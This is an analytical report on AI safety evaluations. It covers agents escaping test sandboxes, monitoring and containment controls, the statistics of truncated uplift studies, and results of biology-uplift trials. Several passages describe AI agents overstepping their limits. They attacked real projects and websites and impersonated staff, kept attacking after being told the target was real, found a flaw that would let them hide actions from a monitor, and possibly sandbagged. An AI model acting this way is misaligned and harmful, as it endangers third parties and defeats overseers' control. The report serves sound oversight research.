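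Later reviews of the British incident, published by UK AISI and Anthropic on 23 October, are less encouraging. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes them. Mythos 5 often continued its attack even after investigators told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic restarted the model from one point in the original record, it began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. How well an instruction works therefore depends heavily on the model, and evaluators run these tests because they don't yet know what the model will do. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added a misconfigured puzzle with no permitted solution, which can show whether a model gives up or starts looking elsewhere.

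Evaluators can also check that each task is solvable. This should reduce disobedience, because agents seem more likely to go out of bounds when they are stuck. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that each task can be solved, and UK AISI is adding similar checks. But finding the limits of a very capable model requires very hard tasks, and sometimes nobody knows whether these have a solution.

Supervision has become faster and partly automatic. OpenAI now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. After the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert was false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, the responders on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the run continue. OpenAI says its current monitoring would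 have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because the company had already improved its monitoring with this incident in mind.

In its own tests, Anthropic has used software that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This avoids waiting minutes or hours for a person to respond, but it works only if the software recognises the action as suspicious.

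A monitor can also miss actions that an agent hides. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from it. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the reviewers have not verified this.

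### Stronger barriers

The three cases mainly show that a stop is weaker when it depends on an agent's compliance than when it is built into the agent's environment. UK AISI now says good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries. It is adding finer controls over what its simulated networks can reach, and evaluators will have to justify internet access each time.

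Anthropic's rules for outside testers make the default an offline sandbox whose only connection is to the model. Testers should check the configuration before every evaluation. Beforehand, they should also ask the model to try to break out, ideally inside a second sandbox, and to stop and report if it succeeds. The company admits that before July it relied largely on one layer of defence.

OpenAI's case shows why a single layer of protection isn't enough, even if it works as intended. The company now runs risky code in separate virtual machines behind two independent sets of network controls, so a single flaw should no longer be enough to get past them. The research environment also no longer includes the software service that the agents misused.

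A simulation is safe only while its barrier contains the agent. This is a particular problem for cybersecurity tests, because they measure the same skills an agent would need to escape. The models that score highest therefore need the strongest barriers, but the evaluator has to choose a barrier before knowing the score. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent containment failures as agents become more capable.

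A tight barrier can also make a test underestimate an agent, because real attackers have the internet and an agent that fails offline might succeed online. UK AISI had accepted the risk of open access for this reason, and says it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

Barriers can also fail because evaluators rely on someone else to build them. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on the summer's failures, notes that OpenAI had disclosed a separate incident in which an environment run by Irregular was also online when it should have been offline. Irregular later traced its customers' disclosures to the same problem in one test scenario. The commentary proposes that testing companies keep records of how they set up each run, so that customers can find out months later whether a fault affected their tests.

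Such failures have continued. On three occasions in October 2026, agents in an outside evaluation probed the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. According to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, the agents accessed no private data. The events involved a company called Trajectory Labs, and the evaluation tested alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Rules written for cybersecurity tests may therefore be too narrow, since an agent with internet access can cause trouble in other tests too.

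### What evaluators can publish

Even a partial result can be an information hazard, because a malicious reader might learn from it which step most beginners fail at or which model is most worth asking. Evaluators therefore hold back details, as Ackerman and colleagues did with their ordered list of tasks.

Details about computer attacks often become less dangerous with time, because companies can fix the flaws. OpenAI told the maker of its software service about the flaws its agents had found and worked with it to check the patches, then published a fairly detailed technical report. Much of that detail is useless against anyone who has installed the patches. Nobody can patch a laboratory method after it becomes public, so a biology team has good reason to publish less.

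The less evaluators publish, the harder it is for anyone else to check their conclusions. In July, Anthropic withheld most of the records of its incidents to protect the affected organisations, and promised to release one lightly edited record. It described the incidents then as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. A month later, when it discussed these incidents together with the British one, it also named two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so that it can keep believing its targets are simulated, and the other was a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Outsiders could have questioned Anthropic's explanation in July, but they would have needed the records to test it properly.

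One compromise is to show everything to trusted outsiders and let them publish their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and saw more than a thousand unedited records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators could say whether the cuts mattered. They wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR and Redwood Research had less freedom when they reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system. They gave the company a 61-page report, published only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had cut. Without a statement about the cuts, readers can't tell whether the missing text was a detail such as a password or the main finding, and such a statement reveals almost nothing to an attacker.

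The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to have more access, including complete records, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved. Anthropic and UK AISI both plan to have METR review their incidents, which would make it an outside investigator in all three cases. Readers who cannot see the evidence will then depend heavily on the judgement of one organisation, which depends on the evaluators for access.

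## What does a result from the early steps establish by itself?

The town council's count of orders was compatible with very different numbers of green fountains. A simple identity shows why:

P(finish) = P(reach the stopping point) × P(finish, for those who reach it)

A truncated test measures only the first factor. The second is the conditional completion rate, which the phishing researchers had to take from legitimate marketing. The identity also assumes that everyone who finishes passes through the stopping point, so it leaves out people who skip it, such as the prankster who already has food colouring.

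Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns 100 beginners to a group with AI and 100 to a control group. Sixty people in the AI group reach the stopping point, compared with 30 in the control group. Suppose also that 20% of those 30 would finish the task if the test continued. The effect of AI on completion then depends on how many of the 60 in the AI group would finish.

| AI group's conditional completion rate | Control group finishing | AI group finishing |
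|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 12% |
| 10% | 6% | 6% |
| 40% | 6% | 24% |

AI access might double the number of people who finish the task, quadruple it or leave it unchanged. The evaluator sees the same early-step results, 30% and 60%, in all three cases.

A group's completion rate is the fraction that reaches the stopping point times the finishing rate, which is the fraction of those participants who go on to complete the task. The final uplift ratio therefore equals the early ratio times the ratio of the AI group's finishing rate to the control group's. Here the early ratio is 2, so the uplift disappears if the AI group's finishing rate is half the control group's, and becomes negative if it is lower than that. A doubling at the stopping point means a doubling of the final risk only if the two finishing rates are equal.

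### Why the people who arrive may differ

The numbers in the 10% case can appear even when AI has no effect on the later steps, so they don't establish that AI makes those steps harder. It could make them harder, for instance if people who let a chatbot write their plan don't understand it well enough to fix it.

Suppose 30 of every 100 beginners are handy enough to reach the stopping point with or without AI, another 30 can reach it only with AI, and the remaining 40 can't reach it at all. Six of the handy people would finish the whole task, with or without AI, and none of the people who needed AI would. In the control group, six of the 30 people who reach the stopping point would finish, which is 20%. In the AI group, six of 60 would, which is 10%. The AI group's rate is lower because AI access brought 30 weaker people to the stopping point who then failed, not because it made anyone worse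 at the later steps.

The evaluator randomised the original 200 people, so the two full groups were comparable. Access to AI then helped determine which people arrived, so the 30 and the 60 who did are not comparable with each other.

Selection can also hide a real benefit. If AI doubled the number of handy people who finish, from six to twelve, 20% of the AI group's 60 arrivals would finish, the same rate as in the control group. Someone comparing these rates would conclude that AI makes no difference after the stopping point, although it had doubled success among the only people capable of finishing.

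Statisticians call this problem "truncation by death". *Causal Inference* (2017) traces the name to medical studies in which some patients die before researchers can measure their quality of life. It also gives an example from economics, where researchers studying how job training affects wages can see wages only for people who have jobs. Wang (2016), in *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death*, warns that an analysis restricted to survivors may suffer from selection bias.

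Randomising at the start doesn't solve this. According to *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021), randomisation is enough to identify a treatment's effect on survival, given a standard assumption, including that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's results. Even with that assumption, it isn't enough to identify the effect on the later outcome among people who would survive either way. The difficulty comes from what *Truncation by death in the sufficient cause framework* (2026) calls common causes of survival and the outcome. In a task chain, these might be patience or manual skill, which help people both reach the stopping point and get beyond it.

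Evaluators have one advantage over the medical researchers, because a participant who never reaches the stopping point still has a final result (not finishing), while a dead patient has no quality of life to measure. A study that follows people to the end with harmless substitutes can therefore count finishers among everyone it randomised, and selection along the way doesn't bias the comparison. Selection becomes a problem when someone compares only the participants who reached the stopping point.

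One task in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows that an early result can favor one group while the final result favors the other. Beginners had to assemble two pieces of DNA. They passed the milestone if at least one piece was nearly correct, and succeeded fully if both were exactly right. In the AI group, 22 of 77 people passed the milestone (28.6%), compared with 18 of 76 in the control group (23.7%). But only 12 people in the AI group succeeded fully, compared with 14 in the control group. Among those who passed the milestone, 55% of the AI group and 78% of the control group succeeded fully.

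If the researchers had stopped at the milestone, AI would have looked slightly helpful. With so few participants, chance could easily explain both differences. The drop after the milestone could also mean that AI had helped weaker participants reach it, or that its advice was worse for the last part of the task. The researchers caution that they can't cleanly separate AI's effect on individual tasks from participant selection and timing, partly because people could choose which tasks to attempt.

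### How much the early result limits the final one

With no information about the missing factor, the control group's final rate could be anywhere from 0% to 30%, and the AI group's anywhere from 0% to 60%. The AI group's rate minus the control group's could therefore be as low as −30 percentage points, if everyone in the control group who reaches the stopping point finishes and nobody in the AI group does. It could be as high as +60 points if the reverse happens.

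Neither extreme is likely, but an evaluator who wants a narrower range must justify it. If past cases suggest that at most a fifth of the people who get that far finish, with or without AI, the range shrinks to between −6 and +12 points. If everyone who would finish without AI would also finish with it, the lower limit rises to zero. That second assumption can fail, because a chatbot can give confident wrong advice, and a beginner may follow it when he would otherwise have found a correct guide online.

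Bounds can also help a researcher who has data on the later steps but doesn't know which arrivals needed AI to get there. *A unified framework for bounding causal effects* (2024) calls comparing the observed survivors a "natural but crude temptation" and derives bounds on the effect instead. In the 10% case, if AI never prevents anyone from reaching the stopping point, half of the AI group's 60 arrivals would have got there without it. That half could include anywhere from none to all six of the finishers, so its completion rate is between 0% and 20%, compared with 20% in the control group. For people who would arrive either way, the effect of AI on the later steps is therefore between −20 points and zero. The raw comparison of 10% with 20% gives a single figure of −10 points, which doesn't show this uncertainty.

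All these ranges are calculated as if the 30% and 60% were exact. In a real study, both figures have a margin of error, which makes the ranges wider.

An evaluator can conclude more from early failure than from early success, because the share of people who finish can't exceed the share who reach the stopping point. Suppose none of 20 people with AI reaches it. If the true rate were 14%, this would happen about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05), and at any higher rate it would happen less often. So 14% is the 95% upper limit on the share who would reach the stopping point, and therefore on the share who would finish.

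Whether 14% is reassuring depends on the harm. The town council could probably accept that limit, but for an attack that might kill thousands of people, an evaluator would want a much lower one. Getting it below 1% requires testing 299 people and having all of them fail.

The limit also holds only for the same kind of people, following the same route, with the same resources and time. Applying it to real attackers means assuming that success rates measured in the test also hold, or set an upper limit, in real use (a *transport assumption*). The interviews by Paskov and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this assumption. Researchers can't recruit malicious actors, so they use students or professionals, who have different motives and constraints. They also have to restrict participants to a few routes to keep the study manageable. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route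 doesn't rule it out on the others.

The resources include whatever software surrounds the model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, managed to exploit a common type of software flaw in 5% of cases. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better method, it succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt and in all of them with several attempts. A limit calculated from the first test would have been badly wrong for anyone with the second setup.

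For this reason Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. They accept that evaluators could assess misuse of an existing model if the evaluators were better than attackers at finding and exploiting its dangerous uses, for example because they had a version without safety training. They don't think current evaluations meet that condition. On their view, the 14% limit describes how one group did with one version of a system, and a determined attacker may do better with it.

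### What the early result does establish

A result from the early steps can support a claim about those steps without a conditional completion rate. If the study is sound, AI access caused 30 more people per hundred to reach the stopping point. That increase can matter even if the effect on completing the whole task is unknown. For example, a government that relies on suppliers to notice suspicious orders will want to know that AI access doubles the number of people who can place an order that looks legitimate.

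An evaluator can also measure speed. In one task, Hong and colleagues' participants had to keep cells growing through three rounds of transfer to fresh containers. The average time to success was about 33 days in the AI group and 39 in the control group, if people who never succeeded are counted as having taken the whole study period. A beginner who saves six days has time for another attempt, and the authorities may have less time to notice him.

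The median number of attempts needed to succeed in that task was three with AI and four without. This figure is harder to interpret than the one for time because it leaves out people who never succeeded. If AI helps some weaker participants succeed after many tries, the AI group's median can rise even though AI didn't increase the number of attempts anyone needed.

Errors can show why progress stopped. In the DNA task, participants had to request materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI group sent its first requests sooner, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong supplies. Counting any request as success would therefore have shown faster progress with AI, while counting only correct requests would have shown little difference. At its mock shop, the town council can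 likewise count completed orders or check whether the pump fits the dispenser.

Recording participants' answers during a task helps show where they stall. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, participants entered their best current answer at regular intervals, along with how confident they were. The researchers could use these entries to look for the phase in which the models helped most, and for a point after which the models stopped helping. An evaluator who had only the final score couldn't tell whether a participant had been stuck since the first hour or was still improving when time ran out.

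The groups are harder to compare at later steps, because only people who passed the earlier steps reach them. If the AI group fails more often at the fourth step, this may only mean that more of its weaker members got that far. Comparing the share of each group's original participants who passed each step avoids this problem.

An evaluator cannot determine from early results alone whether a gain at the stopping point usually leads to a gain at the end. That requires studies that measure both.

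### What a fair comparison needs

Even the claim about the early steps depends on how the evaluator ran the study. The evaluator has to analyze everyone who was randomly assigned, including people who drop out. Hong and colleagues counted 25 people who left early or attended too few sessions as not having completed the study's tasks. Counted this way, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the control group succeeded at the cell-growing task, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended regularly, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.025).

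The second comparison leaves out people who barely took part, which could bias it. Attendance comes after random assignment, and a frustrated beginner without a chatbot may be more likely to give up. In this trial, 64 people in each group attended regularly, which is somewhat reassuring, but those in one group could still have been more able than those in the other.

Some studies instead compare each person's work with and without a model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ten participants without a science background had access to the models on alternate tasks. This removes differences in ability between the groups, but it can also mix the two conditions, because what a participant learns from a model on one task may help him on a later task without it.

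**Keeping AI away from the control group has become difficult.** One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues contrasted this with a drug trial, where the control group probably couldn't get the drug, whereas anyone with a phone can use AI. If a fifth of the control group in the worked example secretly used AI and benefited as much as the AI group did, the share of the control group reaching the stopping point would rise from 30% to 36%. The measured effect of AI would then fall from 30 percentage points to 24.

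Participants can also undermine the comparison without cheating, for example if someone in the AI group passes on a chatbot's advice to someone in the control group over lunch. The interviewees suggested scheduling the groups at different times, providing restricted laptops, blocking AI sites on the network and offering an amnesty after the study, in which people can admit to using AI without losing their pay. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on both the devices and the network. In a survey at the end, four of the 76 people in their control group said they had occasionally used AI to study, and excluding those four changed none of the conclusions.

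Ordinary search engines now show AI-written summaries, so the control group in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which worked without models, had to use a search setting that hides them. The platform logged use of its own models, but the researchers couldn't rule out that people in this group used others elsewhere. They thought cheating unlikely because most of the people doing the written tasks worked in person for an hourly wage, with no bonus for good answers. A bonus might make participants try as hard as a real attacker would, but it would also give the control group a reason to cheat.

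**The study needs enough participants.** With 20 people in each group, the rates in the worked example would mean that 12 people arrived with AI and six without. If AI had no effect, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear by chance about 11% of the time. An evaluator would normally report no significant difference, although the data would be compatible with anything from no effect to a gain of more than 50 percentage points.

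Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. By that standard, a study needs roughly 65 people in each group to detect a difference between 30% and 60% at an early step, but about 585 in each group to detect a difference between final rates of 6% and 12%. A study far too small to measure an effect on finishing may therefore still give a clear result for planning or acquisition.

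Most existing studies are fairly small. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of people using language models on harmful tasks. Four gave no sample size, and two had ten or fewer people in each condition. Even a large study can be too small if the task is harder than its designers expected. Hong and colleagues assumed when planning their trial that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the three core tasks. So few participants completed them that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

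A finding of no significant difference shows little by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers state in advance the largest effect they would consider harmless, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. They give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. That threshold doesn't work for an easy early step, because the success rate can't rise that much. If 30% of the control group reaches the stopping point unaided, even an AI system that got everyone there would increase the rate only by a factor of 3.3.

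A result from the early steps measures a model's full ability only if the model is trying to help. If the model refuses dangerous requests, the study measures its safeguards as well as its knowledge. That is fine for learning what an ordinary user gets from the public product, but it may understate what an attacker could get by evading the safeguards. Hong and colleagues' participants used models without safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous exchanges. A model might also deliberately underperform, or sandbag, if it recognises that it is being tested. Barnett and Thiergart say that training a model on examples of the task might force it to show what it can do, but this works only if such examples are available.

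The model can also change during the study. One interviewee preparing a cybersecurity experiment found that, after an update, a model that had been running code and installing tools began to refuse more often, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If an update reaches every participant with AI access at the same time, the comparison with the control group may still be sound, but the result doesn't apply to a single version of the model. Developers could prevent this by guaranteeing researchers access to a fixed version until the study ends.

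Participants also know whether they have AI, since no convincing placebo for a chatbot exists. Someone who expects it to help may try harder, and someone denied it may give up sooner. Researchers can at least hide who had AI from the people who judge the results, as Hong and colleagues did by mixing the two groups' samples before the staff assessed them.

Results also depend on how well people use the model. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift in people who had never used such a system, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of practice. Researchers can measure this skill beforehand and balance it between the groups, or train everyone, as Hong and colleagues did for four hours. Another interviewee complained that many studies measure how well people use AI for a task today, while those deciding whether to release a model want to know how well people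 will use it in a few years.

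## What have studies found that stop at an answer or a plan?

Suppose the town council had ended its fountain test when the volunteers handed in their written plans. It would still have to decide which plans were good. One volunteer carefully describes the dye, budget and timing, but her plan would fail because the pump needs a wall socket and there is none near the fountain. Another writes half a page with no budget, but her plan would turn the water green. A judge who awards a point for each sensible detail would still prefer the first plan.

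People who grade plans for biological attacks have the same problem, and they can't settle a disagreement by trying the plans out.

### How graders score a plan

The simplest method is to ask specialists for an overall judgement. Anthropic has experts work through an attack scenario with a model, then rate the model's uplift and the plan's feasibility. Uplift runs from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts could offer). Feasibility runs from 0 (fundamental errors in several steps) to 3 (a motivated expert could carry out the plan without significant changes). Specialists can disagree widely on such scales. Anthropic reports that two of the three chemistry experts who tested Claude Mythos 5.1 found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a 0.

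A rubric, which lists what a good plan should contain and gives points for each item, makes grading more consistent. But a fatal error may lower the total by only a few points. If the council's rubric has 20 points and the pump is worth two, the plan with the wrong pump can still score 18. For this reason, Anthropic's graders also count fatal errors. They mark virology protocols (written laboratory instructions for working with a virus) with a 96-point rubric that includes 18 "critical failures", any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

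A chatbot can raise the average score while reducing the number of workable plans. Suppose it raises the volunteers' average from 10 to 16 by supplying budgets, timings and shopping lists. It also confidently recommends the wrong pump, so the number of workable plans falls from five in 20 to three. The chatbot then appears to make the prank much easier if we use the average score, but to reduce the risk to the fountain if we count workable plans.

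### Two studies from 2024

For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND had 36 people with varying expertise plan attacks, using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two language models. Compared with plans made using the internet alone, plans scored slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. Participants used the public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help.

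In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI tested how much a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions helped 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the experts' scores on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness. The students' scores rose by 0.25 and 0.41. These differences were not statistically significant either. Both studies tested models that are now far out of date, so their results are mainly useful as a baseline.

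### Beginners answering hard questions

Later models have helped beginners much more, at least with written questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* covered eight sets of biology tasks and had 57 participants. Ten with no science background answered written questions, while the other 47, who had scientific training and could program, did longer design and coding tasks. All 57 counted as novices because they had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those with AI access could compare answers from several models.

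Access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times the control group's accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But they label that interval as an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). The ratio of the rounded accuracies is closer to 3.4. The gain is large by either measure, though novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong.

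Strict marking explains some of the low scores. On several of the tests, participants had to select all the true statements in a list and none of the false ones. Someone guessing at random on a list of four statements would have a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

On a test of practical virology problems, novices with AI scored 27.7% and those without it scored 5.1%. Expert virologists using the internet scored 22.2%. Novices with AI also beat the experts on two of the other three question sets that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so they might have done better with more time.

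The models sometimes scored much higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49.2%, while novices with AI averaged 25.3%. Novices with AI most clearly beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, where they scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%. But some participants found questions from that test posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early, so the result is weak evidence that people improve on what the models can do alone.

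The task closest to writing a plan was a long virology design exercise, the only one of the eight sets on which AI access did not help. Participants scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suspect they removed the hardest part by giving everyone the key scientific paper. They also accidentally left out a required section of the instructions for human participants, so this result is weak evidence either way.

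Participants in both groups were overconfident. When people with AI said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for people without it. AI access made people's confidence somewhat more accurate, but anyone who relied on that confidence while following a plan with many steps would still be badly misled.

### Biologists writing laboratory protocols

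Anthropic has tested people with much more training and publishes the results in its system cards, which are reports on the testing of each new model. In one series of trials, biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence had to write a complete protocol for producing a difficult virus. The method is already in the scientific literature. The biologists used versions of the models without the usual safeguards.

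Anthropic reported that participants using Claude Opus 4.5 scored an average of 0.668 out of 1, which was 1.97 times the score of a control group that had only the internet. The Opus 4.5 group's protocols still contained an average of 5.8 of the 18 fatal errors. In its card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic revised the average score to 0.61 and the average number of fatal errors to 5.6.

The table shows the average number of fatal errors with successive models.

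| Protocols written with | Days allowed | Fatal errors (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 4.3 |

The number has fallen overall, but the comparison is rough. The Opus 4.6 group may have done worse than the Opus 4.5 group because it had one less day. The difference may also be due to chance, since each group had only ten people. The Mythos Preview group had twelve people, and its protocols were significantly better than those of a control group of six.

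Protocols written with Mythos Preview had about a third fewer fatal errors on average than those written with Opus 4.6. An evaluator who looked only at these averages would see steady progress towards a dangerous capability, but the best protocol written with each model had two fatal errors, so none was workable.

Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview as an agent five times, with no biologist involved. Its protocols averaged 4.0 fatal errors, about as many as the protocols from biologists who used the model. The biologists, like the novices, seem to have added little to the written result.

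**Anthropic changed its threshold between these trials.** For Opus 4.5, it had said in advance that an average below 4.5 fatal errors, or a score more than twice the control group's, would be an important sign of growing capability. The model's score was 1.97 times the control group's, just short of the second threshold. In the card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the fatal-error threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts, saying this better represented the obstacles people meet when they turn a protocol into physical work. The change made no difference for Opus 4.6, which was far from either figure, but it did for Mythos Preview, the next model in the table, whose average of 4.3 was below the old threshold and above the new one.

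The stricter threshold is defensible, since a protocol with four fatal errors fails, as does one with eight. But it is odd to set a threshold on the average, because the danger comes from the few protocols with no fatal errors. If a participant had an independent 10% chance of making each of the 18 errors, the average would be 1.8, and about 15% of protocols would have none (0.9^18 ≈ 0.15). At an average of 4.3, the same calculation gives less than 1%. A skilled participant probably avoids many of the errors at once, so more protocols would be free of fatal errors than in this calculation, even with the same average.

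### From known methods to new scenarios

Anthropic has run separate trials on inventing an attack, which is harder than copying a published method. For Opus 4.6, it gave 20 molecular biologists up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows. Those with the model scored about twice as high as the control group, but the graders did not broadly agree that any single plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. Ten biologists using Mythos Preview then spent up to 16 hours planning a catastrophic scenario, and even their best plan had technical gaps. Anthropic says the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

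Experts who use the models produce better plans. Those who tested Mythos Preview could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios, and those who tested Mythos 5 in June 2026 also rated their own scenarios as largely feasible. These results are hard to attribute to the models, because experts can fill in what a model leaves out and may be generous when grading plans they helped write.

The cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 no longer list the virology protocol trial. For Mythos 5, Anthropic instead asked five teams of three non-experts to plan a catastrophic attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, with the least on acquisition and production. Every plan had critical gaps.

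The company got a more worrying result from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams, which suggests that Mythos 5 made up for the missing expertise, though generalists would take the top two places one time in five if the ranking were random. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but no team worked without the model to test that estimate.

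When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, the specialists did slightly better, though the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. In a separate test, technical staff on an Anthropic fellowship tried to design a dangerous agent. Graders rated their plans as only marginally feasible because they had gaps in the laboratory steps and practical arrangements.

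The newest models have not closed these gaps. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the company's threshold for help with novel weapons. Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. According to passages Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, no report in that model's planning exercise, or in earlier ones, has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Yet 13 of 16 participants on one of its two scenarios, and 14 of 16 on the other, said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model.

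People can feel greatly helped and still produce a plan that fails. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most with subjects they knew least about. One cautioned that this might partly be because people struggle to spot errors outside their own field. Feedback from the Mythos 5.1 tests fits that explanation, since users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others tended to carry them forward.

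All these conclusions depend on a small number of graders. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, agrees that the model probably doesn't reach the threshold for novel weapons, but objects that the judgement may rest on fewer than ten experts and that no third party checked it.

### Scoring instructions without participants

*Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes a cheaper method that UK AISI developed to avoid recruiting biologists for every new model. An evaluator asks a model for detailed instructions for achieving a laboratory goal. In some versions, a second copy of the model criticises the answer and the first revises it. Another model then grades the result ten times against a rubric written by experts, and the evaluator takes the median score.

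The main score runs from 0 to 10, and an answer can reach a level only by meeting the requirements of every level below it. The grader stops at the first unmet requirement, so a fatal error limits the score however good the rest of the answer is. An answer scoring under 5 lacks something essential and would fail as written. Two answers that omit the same early ingredient could both score 2, even though with that ingredient one would have scored 8 and the other only 3. To tell them apart, the grader also gives partial credit for every requirement met anywhere in the answer.

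In one task, models must give instructions for making petunias resistant to a weedkiller without spreading the new gene through pollen. The automatic grader rated 86% of answers from OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, as feasible. When human experts checked a small sample of "feasible" answers from several models, they downgraded more than 70%. If every downgrade took an answer below the cutoff for feasible, and the same proportion applied to o1-preview, only about a quarter of its answers would count as feasible.

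Usually, the answer mentioned a generic version of a key material where the rubric required a named one. The experts applied the rubric strictly, and it isn't clear that the missing name would have stopped a competent scientist for long. The grader can also err in the other direction, by marking down a valid method that is missing from the rubric.

Anthropic's automated tests have a similar weakness. On one virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, a little below Mythos Preview's 0.81. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps worth points on the rubric, and did not think the model had become less capable. Mythos Preview had scored 0.94 on a second task of this kind, yet biologists using it made an average of 4.3 fatal errors in the protocol trial. The tasks and rubrics differ, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat a high automated score as evidence of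 a workable plan.

### Would a good plan work?

Even a perfect written plan leaves the conditional completion rate unknown. Anthropic says a significant gap would remain between a perfect protocol and its execution, because the procedure is hard even for experts. In an earlier card, it warned that success in writing protocols may correlate poorly with success in carrying them out.

A bad plan doesn't prove that someone would fail in practice, either. Graders mark a finished document, but someone in a laboratory can see that a step has failed, ask the chatbot why and try again. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that their text-based tasks leave out this trial and error. A "fatal" error would therefore ruin the attempt only if nobody noticed it in time. The volunteer with the wrong pump would probably discover her mistake when she found nowhere to plug it in, but a subtle error in a biological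 protocol might produce weeks of failures with no obvious cause.

A researcher could use a harmless task such as the petunias to test whether plan scores predict success. Experts would grade many plans, and other people would try to carry them out without knowing the grades. If high-scoring plans succeeded much more often, the scores would be useful evidence about execution. Otherwise, the rubric would be measuring something else, perhaps how thorough a plan looks. None of the planning studies described here ran this test. The hands-on trials in the next section measure laboratory work, but they don't follow graded plans through to a result.

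Anthropic plans to retire one of its written tests, an automated test of DNA designs, because the grader may reject approaches that would work and pass designs that would not function in a living system.

### Too benign, or too much help?

*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with AI help, argues that most of the tasks given to the 57 novices were too benign to show much about biological weapons. The only task it counts as plausibly dual-use (useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes) is the long virology exercise, on which AI access did not help. The post makes the same argument about the researchers' finding that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. If few of the questions were likely to trigger a refusal, the lack of refusals is poor evidence that the safeguards fail.

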